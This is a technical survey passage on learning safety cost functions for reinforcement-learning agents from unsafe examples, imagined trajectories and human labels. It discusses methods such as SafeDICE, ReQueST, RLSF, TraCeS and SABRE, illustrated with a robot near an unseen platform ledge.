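Records of past accidents cause no new harm. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, give the examples of data recorders from crashed cars and toxic chatbot answers that users have reported. Their method uses a small set of recordings that somebody has marked as unwanted and a large unlabelled log that mixes good and bad behaviour. Let $d_N$, $d_U$ and $d_P$ be the shares of time that the unwanted recordings, the unlabelled log and the good behaviour spend on each state and action. If a share $\alpha$ of the log is unwanted, then

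$$d_U=(1-\alpha)\,d_P+\alpha\,d_N\quad\Rightarrow\quad d_P=\frac{d_U-\alpha\,d_N}{1-\alpha}$$

The value of $\alpha$ is unknown, but it cannot exceed the smallest value of $d_U/d_N$, because $d_P$ cannot be negative. Jang and colleagues use this upper bound as their estimate. The estimate is exact if the unwanted behaviour includes something that the good behaviour never does.

Suppose that robots in the accident recordings spend 20% of their time on the west ledge and 80% in the middle of the platform, while robots in the unlabelled log spend 2% on the ledge and 98% in the middle. Dividing the log's share by the recordings' share gives 0.1 for the ledge and about 1.2 for the middle, and the estimate of $\alpha$ is the smaller ratio, 0.1. Subtracting the unwanted part leaves $(0.02-0.1\times0.2)/0.9=0$ for the ledge and 1 for the middle. The algorithm then trains a policy to imitate what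 is left, so the policy stays off the west ledge. The east ledge appears in neither dataset, so its ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Accident records cover only the kinds of accident that have already happened and been recorded.

Developers can easily produce unsafe examples with a language model, and they need no simulator, because the text itself is the unsafe example. They write prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, people label the answers, and a cost model learns to predict the labels. A harmful answer usually does much less damage on a tester's screen than it would if sent to a user. This method misses the kinds of harm that no prompt writer thought of. User reports can reveal some of these, but only after somebody has received the harmful answer.

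### Asking about behaviour that never happened

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues ask a person to judge imagined behaviour. Their method, ReQueST, needs a generator, a model of how episodes start and what each action leads to. In their experiments, they usually trained the generator on data from an agent that acted at random. ReQueST uses the generator to invent trajectories, and the person labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. Four networks learn to predict these labels, and the reward model averages their predictions and converts the result into a reward.

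The program searches for a trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the generator and $J$ measures how useful a label would be. In each round, it makes one trajectory for each of four versions of $J$:

- **Uncertainty:** the four networks disagree about the labels.
- **Predicted reward:** the reward model rates the behaviour highly. If it is wrong, the user's labels will correct it before an agent can exploit the error.
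- **Predicted danger:** the reward model rates the behaviour as poorly as possible, which adds unsafe examples that an ordinary agent would rarely produce.
- **Novelty:** the trajectory is far from everything the user has already labelled.

The networks train again after each round, and the process stops when the user is satisfied with the reward model. An agent then plans its actions using the generator and the learned reward.

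On the platform, a search for uncertainty could miss the east ledge, since the networks may all give the same wrong answer there. A search for predicted danger would go to the west ledge, where the danger is already known. A search for novelty would be much more likely to reach the east ledge, since it is the part of the platform furthest from the log.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how realistic the trajectories have to be. When it is zero, the program may put the agent anywhere, even if no sequence of actions leads there. At the highest setting, every state must match the generator's prediction from the previous state and action.

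In the best-known test, an agent moved around a square containing a goal and a trap. Researchers trained it from a corner far from the trap, then tested it from the opposite corner, where the trap lay between it and the goal. With ReQueST, the reward model classified every unsafe state correctly and the agent never entered the trap. The baselines, which used feedback only on visited states, classified none of the unsafe states correctly, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

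This is good evidence for asking about places the agent has not been, but it provides little evidence about learned generators. Reddy and colleagues wrote the movement rule by hand and set $\lambda$ to zero. Each trajectory was a single step from the start to any point on the map, so the program could place the agent directly in the trap. The user was a program that knew the true map and always gave the correct label. Asking about random points on the map also worked, although it took more labels. Reddy and colleagues describe the task as a sanity check in which realistic trajectories should not succeed.

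The experiment with a car-racing game seen from above did use a learned generator, and leaving the road counted as unsafe. ReQueST again did better than asking about real driving. Removing the search for predicted danger hurt the most, because the car rarely left the road without it. The most realistic setting of $\lambda$ worked best here. With $\lambda$ at zero, the images looked less realistic, and a person might struggle to label them. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because less realistic trajectories can reach dangers farther from the generator's training data but may make no sense to the person labelling them.

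### People, cliffs and a learned 3D world

Both of those tests used simulated users. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with paid contractors in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, using a three-dimensional arena seen in first person. The agent had to eat three apples, one behind a gate. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge.

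Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying not to fall, which produced 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds each. A network learned from these to predict what the agent would see after each action. Contractors then watched short videos generated by this network, 500 of random actions and 200 that the program had optimised for high or low predicted reward. Under each video they drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. This feedback took only ten hours.

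The agent trained with ReQueST ate two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to fall. ReQueST reduced the number of falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20, and all the falls that remained were mistakes contractors made while recording. The arena was simulated, so neither method put a real robot at risk.

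Because of those mistakes, some recordings showed falls. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with a fall, retrained the network, collected new feedback and trained the agent again. The agent was about as safe as before. At first sight, this suggests that a generator can learn about danger from safe data alone.

The method may have worked because the contractors were told to give the lowest possible rating as soon as the agent got too close to the edge, without waiting for a fall. The network therefore only had to show the edge, which appeared often in the safe recordings. Like the barrier function of Yang and colleagues, the method depends on near-danger states, but here people recognise them in imagined videos.

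Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no intermediate states between safe and unsafe. If a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, the change is almost instant. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups in the hope that the model will generalise to porcelain. People also have to recognise the danger, and the safe recordings have to cover the relevant places. For a task such as helicopter flight, few people may be skilled enough to make the safe recordings.

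The imagined videos were also often blurry, and contractors were told to give a neutral rating of zero whenever they couldn't tell what was happening. This rule is reasonable for an occasional bad frame, but a generator is likely to produce its worst images in places where it has the least training data, so the rule could label an unfamiliar danger as neutral.

### What a generator trained on safe data leaves out

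Suppose a video generator has been trained on the part of the platform log that stops at 12 metres, and a program uses it to make a video of the robot driving from there past the east edge. The generator's training data has no recordings of the floor ending in the east, so the video might show more floor. A person would correctly label that video safe, but the cost function would then have a wrong label at the real east ledge, where before it had none.

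*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) defines hallucination as output that looks plausible but does not match reality. It traces these errors to three learned parts of a world model, which compress the image, predict the next state and turn that prediction back into an image. An error in an early part spreads through the later ones. In the platform example, the user sees only the final image, which may look fine.

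*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) provides direct evidence that generators favour success. It tested four released robot world models from two families on actions known to fail. The models reacted weakly to changes in the actions and often predicted something close to success. After researchers fine-tuned a model on successful demonstrations alone, 90% of its predictions for failures on a real robot arm still looked like successes, according to an automatic measure.

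*WorldFailBench* (2026) compared robot runs imagined by world models with reference runs of the same policies. Some models predicted success rates well but misrepresented which failures occurred or when. They also often understated how much a change in the scene affected success. Such errors would give a cost function unsafe examples with the wrong cause or a label that starts at the wrong moment.

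Other researchers report better results. The world model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations, but it produced realistic failures on one dataset. In its videos, a robot arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it. However, the model's earlier training may have included failed movements. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) also shows videos of failures that its model generated from wrong actions. Both papers present these videos as examples, which don't show how often the models get failures right.

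The kind of failure probably explains part of the disagreement. An arm that stops short of a cup makes a familiar movement and ends it too soon, so a model that has learned how the arm moves has learned the motion needed to simulate the miss. A fall from the platform involves motion that appears nowhere in a safe log, so a model that simulates missed grasps well may still be unable to simulate a fall. The failures that matter most for safety are often of this second kind.

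### Putting real failures into the model

Developers can produce failures for a generator to learn from. *World Models Dream of Success* changes the actions in successful demonstrations by small to large amounts, then runs them in a simulator or on a robot to see which ones fail. It fine-tunes the model on the results together with the original demonstrations. In a separate evaluation on the robot arm, 33% of failures looked like successes after this fine-tuning, compared with 90% after training on successes alone.

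The source of the failures mattered more than their number. With equal numbers of failures and equal training, the gap between the predicted values of successes and failures was 0.124 when the model trained on changed demonstrations, but only 0.014 when it trained on failures that a policy had recently made by itself. One possible reason is that a changed demonstration starts like a success and differs from it mainly in the actions, so the model has to learn what those actions do.

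*WorldGuide* (2026) combines failures from two sources. Random disturbances and scripted errors in a simulator produce many kinds of crude mistake, such as knocking an object over. Half-trained policies produce failures close to success, such as letting go of an object slightly too early. A cost function needs both, because it learns what kinds of danger exist from the crude mistakes and where each danger begins from the failures close to success.

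Wrong labels are a separate problem, and developers can avoid some of them by labelling what really happened. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a classifier trained to predict spills. A world model received the first three frames of a recording and predicted the next thirteen. The classifier learned from the predicted frames, with labels that showed whether a spill occurred in the recording. If the world model missed a spill, the label still marked it. The classifier also trained on the same kind of imperfect prediction that it would receive in use. But every label required a real recording, so this method cannot add a danger that nobody has recorded.

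Imagined unsafe examples remain largely untested against real ones. No study seems to have compared them directly by training one cost function on imagined failures and another on real ones, then counting the dangers each misses on a real robot. The closest evidence comes from Rahtz and colleagues, whose agent rarely fell in the actual arena even though its reward model had learned only from imagined videos. That result covers one kind of danger, which was visible from a distance and well represented in the recordings.

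On the platform, the engineers could change a recorded eastward drive so that each new run goes a little further. The first runs would be harmless and would record views of the approach to the ledge. The last run would end in a fall, so the engineers could use a cheap toy car with the same camera to give the generator a real example of the east drop. But the toy car would be lighter than the robot and would stop sooner, so the engineers would still have to work out how far from the edge the robot's unsafe states begin.

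## Which behaviour should a person be asked to label?

Toy-car crashes and generated videos usually still need a person to label them, and agents produce far more behaviour than anyone can watch. Active learning algorithms choose which examples a person will label. The most common rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples where the classifier's prediction is least certain. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this rule to work by Lewis and Gale in 1994 and describes a system that uses it to request feedback after each episode on only the most uncertain states and actions.

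### Confident errors

Uncertainty sampling can miss optimistic extrapolation, because a classifier's wrong prediction can be a confident one. A standard measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probability of danger $p$:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when $p$ is one half and approaches zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

For the straight-line platform classifier, with log-odds of danger $1-x$ at $x$ metres from the west edge, the entropy is 1 bit at the border of the west ledge, about 0.002 bits at 10 metres, and less than a millionth of a bit on the east ledge. Uncertainty sampling would therefore select the east ledge last. A classifier that reverted to a 1% probability of danger would have an entropy of 0.08 bits there, the same as on the unexplored floor beside it and far less than at the western border. With either classifier, the person's first labels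 would only refine the border of a ledge the robot already knows.

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) study confident errors of this kind. In their example, a classifier is trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two animals in this data, so the classifier confidently labels a white dog as a cat. They argue that such errors tend to cluster, because one gap in the training data affects many similar examples.

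Their method takes the examples that a classifier confidently assigns to one class and groups them by features and confidence scores. It asks a person to label one example from each group, then favours groups where it has found errors or asked few questions. Suppose the engineers photograph the whole platform and divide it into 20 one-metre sections. The straight-line classifier labels 19 of them safe, so asking about each of those sections would find the east ledge within 19 questions.

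*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) proposes searching for places where errors are more common than the confidence scores imply. If a classifier is 99% confident about each of 100 examples, one error is normal, but 20 would reveal a blind spot.

These searches need a collection of examples that includes the danger. The robot's own recordings don't include the east ledge until it has been there, so the engineers would need photographs or synthesised queries like ReQueST's.

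### Asking about new behaviour

Chirra and colleagues' algorithm, RLSF, selects trajectories for labelling by novelty. A trajectory is novel if it contains at least a set number of states whose cells are still empty. In each cycle, RLSF runs the current policy, shows a person the novel trajectories, retrains the cost classifier on all the labels so far and updates the policy.

To assign a state $s$ to a cell, the algorithm uses SimHash, which computes

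$$\phi(s)=\operatorname{sgn}(As)$$

where $A$ is a matrix of random numbers with $n$ rows and the sign function turns each of the $n$ results into 1 or −1. States with the same code share a cell. Two states that point in similar directions from the origin are likely to have the same code. If the angle between them is 18 degrees, each sign differs with a probability of 10%, so ten signs all agree with a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. More rows make the cells smaller.

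If the robot's only input were its distance from the west edge, every place on the platform would have the same code, because scaling the distance by a positive number never changes a sign. The east ledge would then count as familiar from the start. The robots in the experiments had many sensor readings, which makes it less likely, but still possible, that different places share a code.

With suitable inputs, novelty sampling can select runs that the other rules miss. Suppose the robot makes 100 new runs, one of which goes east beyond 12 metres for the first time, and a person has time to label ten. Novelty sampling selects that run. Random sampling has a 10% chance of including it, and entropy sampling with the straight-line classifier might well rank it last.

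Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling, which used about 1,950 trajectories, with random and entropy sampling, which had a budget of 2,000. They ran random and entropy sampling both with a constant number of queries per round and with a number that fell over time. Entropy sampling did better than random sampling, and the falling schedule did better than the constant one, but novelty sampling outperformed every combination. In a separate test, the classifier was less accurate on novel trajectories than on familiar ones, which supports the reasoning behind novelty sampling.

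The comparison averaged only three runs per method. It doesn't separate the effect of which trajectories are labelled from the effect of when they are labelled, because novelty sampling also determines the timing, with many label requests early and fewer as the agent runs out of new places. The comparison also left out disagreement between several networks, a common measure of uncertainty that takes more computation.

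Novelty sampling chooses among recordings that already exist. If the first eastward run ends in a fall, the person labels it afterwards.

### One label for many steps

Labelling every step is slow, so Chirra and colleagues let a person give one label to a whole segment of up to 1,000 steps. If $p_t$ is the estimated probability that step $t$ is safe, the segment is safe with probability $\prod_t p_t$. The direct approach would fit this product to the labels, with a loss of $-\log(1-\prod_t p_t)$ for an unsafe segment.

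Multiplying the steps' safety probabilities fails on long segments. If a classifier gives each of 500 steps a 90% chance of being safe, the product is about $10^{-23}$. The loss on an unsafe segment is then almost zero, so the classifier learns nothing about which step was unsafe. When Chirra and colleagues tried using this loss directly, its gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

They replace it with a surrogate loss, an easier substitute:

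$$-\sum_t\log(1-p_t)\ \text{ for an unsafe segment,}\qquad -\sum_t\log p_t\ \text{ for a safe one}$$

In effect, every step gets the label of its segment, and the network trains as an ordinary classifier. The surrogate loss is provably never smaller than the direct loss, so reducing the surrogate also limits the direct loss.

The new labels are wrong for the safe steps of unsafe segments, which pushes the estimated cost up. For example, if each run on the platform is one segment and six of ten runs end in a fall, the harmless starting point has six unsafe labels and four safe ones. The classifier would label it unsafe. For an ideal classifier, the total overestimate for a policy $\pi$ is

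$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}\bigl[s_t,a_t\text{ is safe and }d_b>d_g\bigr]\Bigr]$$

where $d_b$ and $d_g$ measure how often a state and action appear in unsafe and safe segments. Only labels on single steps are certain to remove the bias. In simulated driving, an untrained policy was so unsafe that nearly every long segment would have been unsafe, so Chirra and colleagues used single steps there.

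They compared their agents with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm, with access to the true cost. These are the results for seven tasks where any violation was forbidden. The violation rate is the share of steps with a violation, and the PPO-Lagrangian figures come from the best of several runs.

| Task | Violations, known cost | Violations, learned cost | Reward compared with known cost | Trajectories labelled |
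|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 0.40% | 1.90% | 80% | 890 |
| Car Circle | 0.84% | 0.54% | 65% | 1,063 |
| Biased Pendulum | 0% | 0% | 101% | 3,939 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 3.91% | 0.01% | 71% | 647 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.42% | 0.06% | 76% | 4,113 |
| Hopper | 0.19% | 0.29% | 83% | 1,925 |
| Walker2d | 0.16% | 0.05% | 94% | 4,170 |

The learned cost often led to fewer violations and less reward, as expected when a cost is too high. Raising the budget by a constant improved the results on Car Circle, but the guarantee then holds only if the constant is no larger than the bias, which nobody knows in advance.

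In four harder tasks with obstacles and a positive budget, the agent trained with the learned cost stayed within the budget on three and slightly exceeded it on the fourth, where the agent trained with the known cost also exceeded it. These tasks needed a label for every step because contact with an obstacle is so brief. In one of them, the algorithm selected about 7,900 trajectories of 1,000 steps, or about 7.9 million labels. At the 0.8 seconds per observation measured in Pong, a person would need about 73 days without a break to provide them.

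A script, not a person, computed all of these labels from the true cost. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback would be noisier.

### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee that a policy within budget on the learned cost is truly safe depends on this upward bias and on feedback for every state. For any one policy, feedback on the states it visits would be enough, but each update can take the policy to new states, which are labelled only after it has visited them. On the platform, the guarantee would cover a robot that stayed west of 12 metres, but would no longer hold the first time the robot went further east.

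Chirra and colleagues report that their agents became too cautious rather than too bold when the algorithm discarded old labels. One reason they suggest is that false alarms can last longer than missed dangers.

### Finding the step at fault

Instead of spreading a label over every step, TraCeS, the method of Low and Kumar, learns how much each step changed the chance that the trajectory is safe. Let $P_t$ be the estimated probability that the trajectory is safe up to step $t$. The score of step $t$ is

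$$\hat P^\Delta_t=\frac{P_t}{P_{t-1}}$$

with $P_{-1}=1$, so the scores multiply to the probability for the whole trajectory. If the estimates are 0.98, 0.97, 0.40 and 0.39, the scores are 0.98, 0.99, 0.41 and 0.98. Most of the blame falls on the third step. The model limits every score to at most 1, so a good action can never undo an earlier violation.

The network stores a summary of the past, so a step's score can depend on how much cost came before it. The policy is then trained to keep the average sum of $\log\hat P^\Delta_t$ above $\log 0.9$, with the aim of making at least 90% of trajectories safe. Unlike RLSF, the method does not require a known cost budget.

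Low and Kumar tested it on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden budget of 25, and its average cost stayed below the budget on all of them. On the eight tasks where they also ran RLSF, it earned more reward on six and used fewer labelled trajectories on six. RLSF exceeded the budget on one task, but had a much lower cost and higher reward on Walker2d. A script again supplied the labels. Both methods started from models pre-trained on a standard dataset, so these results don't show how they would perform on a log with few unsafe examples.

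The model's estimates of blame peaked in the five steps after the total cost passed 25 and were low during long stretches without violations. This is a reasonable inference from the labels, but it singles out the violation that exhausted the budget, even though each of the 24 before it added just as much to the total.

The model also estimates the spread of its log-scores. To choose trajectories for labelling, it divides the spread of the sum of these scores by the mean of that sum. Using this ratio, it can select a trajectory that it considers safe. A log-probability of safety of −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a ratio of magnitude 1, whereas −1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives only 0.1. Labelling every trajectory gave similar results, so the selection saved effort. But this spread, like the disagreement within an ensemble, could be small at the east ledge.

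*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses the same kind of data as SafeDICE: a few trajectories marked as non-preferred and a larger unlabelled set. It applies multiple-instance learning, in which a label covers a bag of examples and the algorithm has to infer the label of each example. Each bag holds $K$ pieces of trajectory, and training makes the average predicted cost of a non-preferred bag higher than that of an unlabelled bag.

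The bags help because a single unlabelled trajectory may be as bad as the non-preferred ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled set is good, a bag of $K$ trajectories contains at least one good one with probability

$$1-(1-\alpha)^K$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, this is 10% for a single trajectory and 99.9% for a bag of 64. A policy then imitates the unlabelled trajectories, giving less weight to those with a high predicted cost.

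With 50 non-preferred and 200 unlabelled trajectories, the method had the lowest cost on three tasks with a speed limit and on one of three navigation tasks. On another navigation task, T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked trajectories, was safer. Larger bags lowered the cost in the swimming task until the benefit levelled off. The method can only learn to penalise features that distinguish the non-preferred trajectories from the unlabelled ones, so if all the recorded accidents happened at night, the learned cost might penalise darkness.

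Developers can also classify whole trajectories instead of assigning blame to individual steps. In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) sort trajectories into desirable and undesirable ones and train a policy to produce desirable ones. They report higher rewards and fewer constraint violations than competing methods on a standard benchmark.

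### Guarantees from yes-or-no answers

RLSF learns about a place after the agent has been there. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, show that an agent can learn from safe-or-unsafe labels without taking a single unsafe action, if several assumptions hold. Their algorithm, SABRE, needs:

- a set of candidate safety functions that includes the true one;
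- a policy already known to be safe, such as standing still;
- a person who never gives a wrong label, and who answers between episodes;
- a learning algorithm that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward.

The person labels only states the agent has already observed, but can judge any action in those states. A robot standing safely at 18.5 metres can therefore learn, without trying it, that driving another metre east is unsafe.

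SABRE keeps every candidate function that agrees with the labels so far. For each action $a$, it then finds the region of disagreement,

$$\{s:\ f(s,a)\ne f'(s,a)\ \text{for some remaining candidates } f,f'\}$$

The agent may use only the known safe policy and policies that all the remaining candidates classify as safe. It receives a reward for reaching states where the candidates disagree about which actions are safe, and a person labels those actions. The labels eliminate candidates, which permits more policies, and the process repeats. At the end, the agent trains on its real task using only policies that are certain to be safe.

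On the platform, the candidates could be all the rules that forbid driving within some unknown distance of either edge. The log does not show where the eastern boundary is, so the robot would drive to 12 metres, stop and request a label for driving further. It would advance only after a "safe" answer and stop before the ledge.

But suppose the engineers include only rules with a western boundary. Every candidate that fits the log then labels the whole eastern side safe. Because the candidates agree, nobody is asked about that side, and the robot drives off the edge. A poor choice of candidates can therefore still cause optimistic extrapolation. The guarantee assumes that the set contains the correct rule, which Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation. Including every possible function would satisfy this assumption, but then a label for one place would give no information about any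 other, and a person would have to judge each place separately.

The algorithm needs relatively few labels. Ignoring other factors, the number of labels grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward, while the number of episodes grows at least as fast as $1/\epsilon$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore multiplies the labels by 3 and the episodes by at least 100. The bound also requires that the environment and the set of candidates are not too complex.

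In a small simulated test with four actions and five-step episodes, SABRE took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes and ended with nearly the same reward as an ordinary agent. It requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. The candidate rules included the true safety rule by design, so the test confirms the theory but does not show how often they would include it elsewhere.

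A person can also answer with a demonstration. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that chooses where the next demonstration should start and end. It picks points that are probably safe but close to a suspected obstacle, so that an expert taking the shortest safe route will pass along the obstacle's edge. This could resolve some of the cells that earlier detours left in doubt. It would be less useful for the east ledge, which does not lie between two places the robot needs to go.

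### Mistakes, delays and hidden dangers

When dangers are rare, many of even a careful person's unsafe labels are wrong. Suppose somebody mislabels 1% of the 10,000 platform visits. About 99 of the 9,900 safe visits get an unsafe label, and so do about 99 of the 100 unsafe ones, so half of all the unsafe labels are wrong. If three people label every visit and the majority decides, only about three safe visits get the wrong label. This works only if their mistakes are independent, and it triples the labour.

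Mistakes in the other direction can invalidate the guarantees. If a person overlooks one dangerous moment in a 500-step segment, RLSF marks all 500 steps as safe, although its proof assumes that unsafe states never receive a safe label. In SABRE, one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the true safety function.

Few studies have tested these methods with real people. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) tested PreSa, which trains a policy directly on preferences and safety labels, with both human and synthetic feedback, and report that it consistently learned safe policies. This is an encouraging sign that the method can handle label noise in simulated control tasks, where the people giving feedback can see what went wrong.

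Labels given in real time also depend on when people react. If the robot drives east at one metre per second and a supervisor presses a button one second after it reaches the ledge, the robot is already at the far edge. A program that treats everything before the button press as safe would mark the entire ledge safe. If the supervisor stops the robot too early, the last recorded state is marked unsafe even though it is harmless.

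Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, account for early stops with a model of the supervisor. The probability of a stop in state $s$ is

$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\Bigl(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $c$ is the unknown cost, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe how cautious the supervisor is. With $\alpha=1$, $\gamma=0.8$ and a single collision of cost 1 ahead, the probability is 10% ten steps before the collision, 40% three steps before and 63% at the collision itself. An algorithm can use the model to work back from the stops to the hazards that probably caused them.

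One hundred volunteers watched nine videos of a simulated agent and said whether, and when, they would stop it. In three of the four videos with plotted stopping times, the model came close to the typical human choice for at least one value of $\gamma$, but in the fourth it did not come close for any value. The value of $\gamma$ also has to match the supervisor, because an algorithm that assumes early stops will place the danger too far ahead if the supervisor reacts late.

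No rule for choosing questions can help if the person doesn't recognise the danger. Suppose a low hedge hides the east drop from the robot's camera, and the engineers send a recording of the approach to somebody who has never seen the platform. That person would honestly label it "safe". Novelty sampling would then treat the states in the recording as familiar, so it would not prioritise showing them to anyone else.
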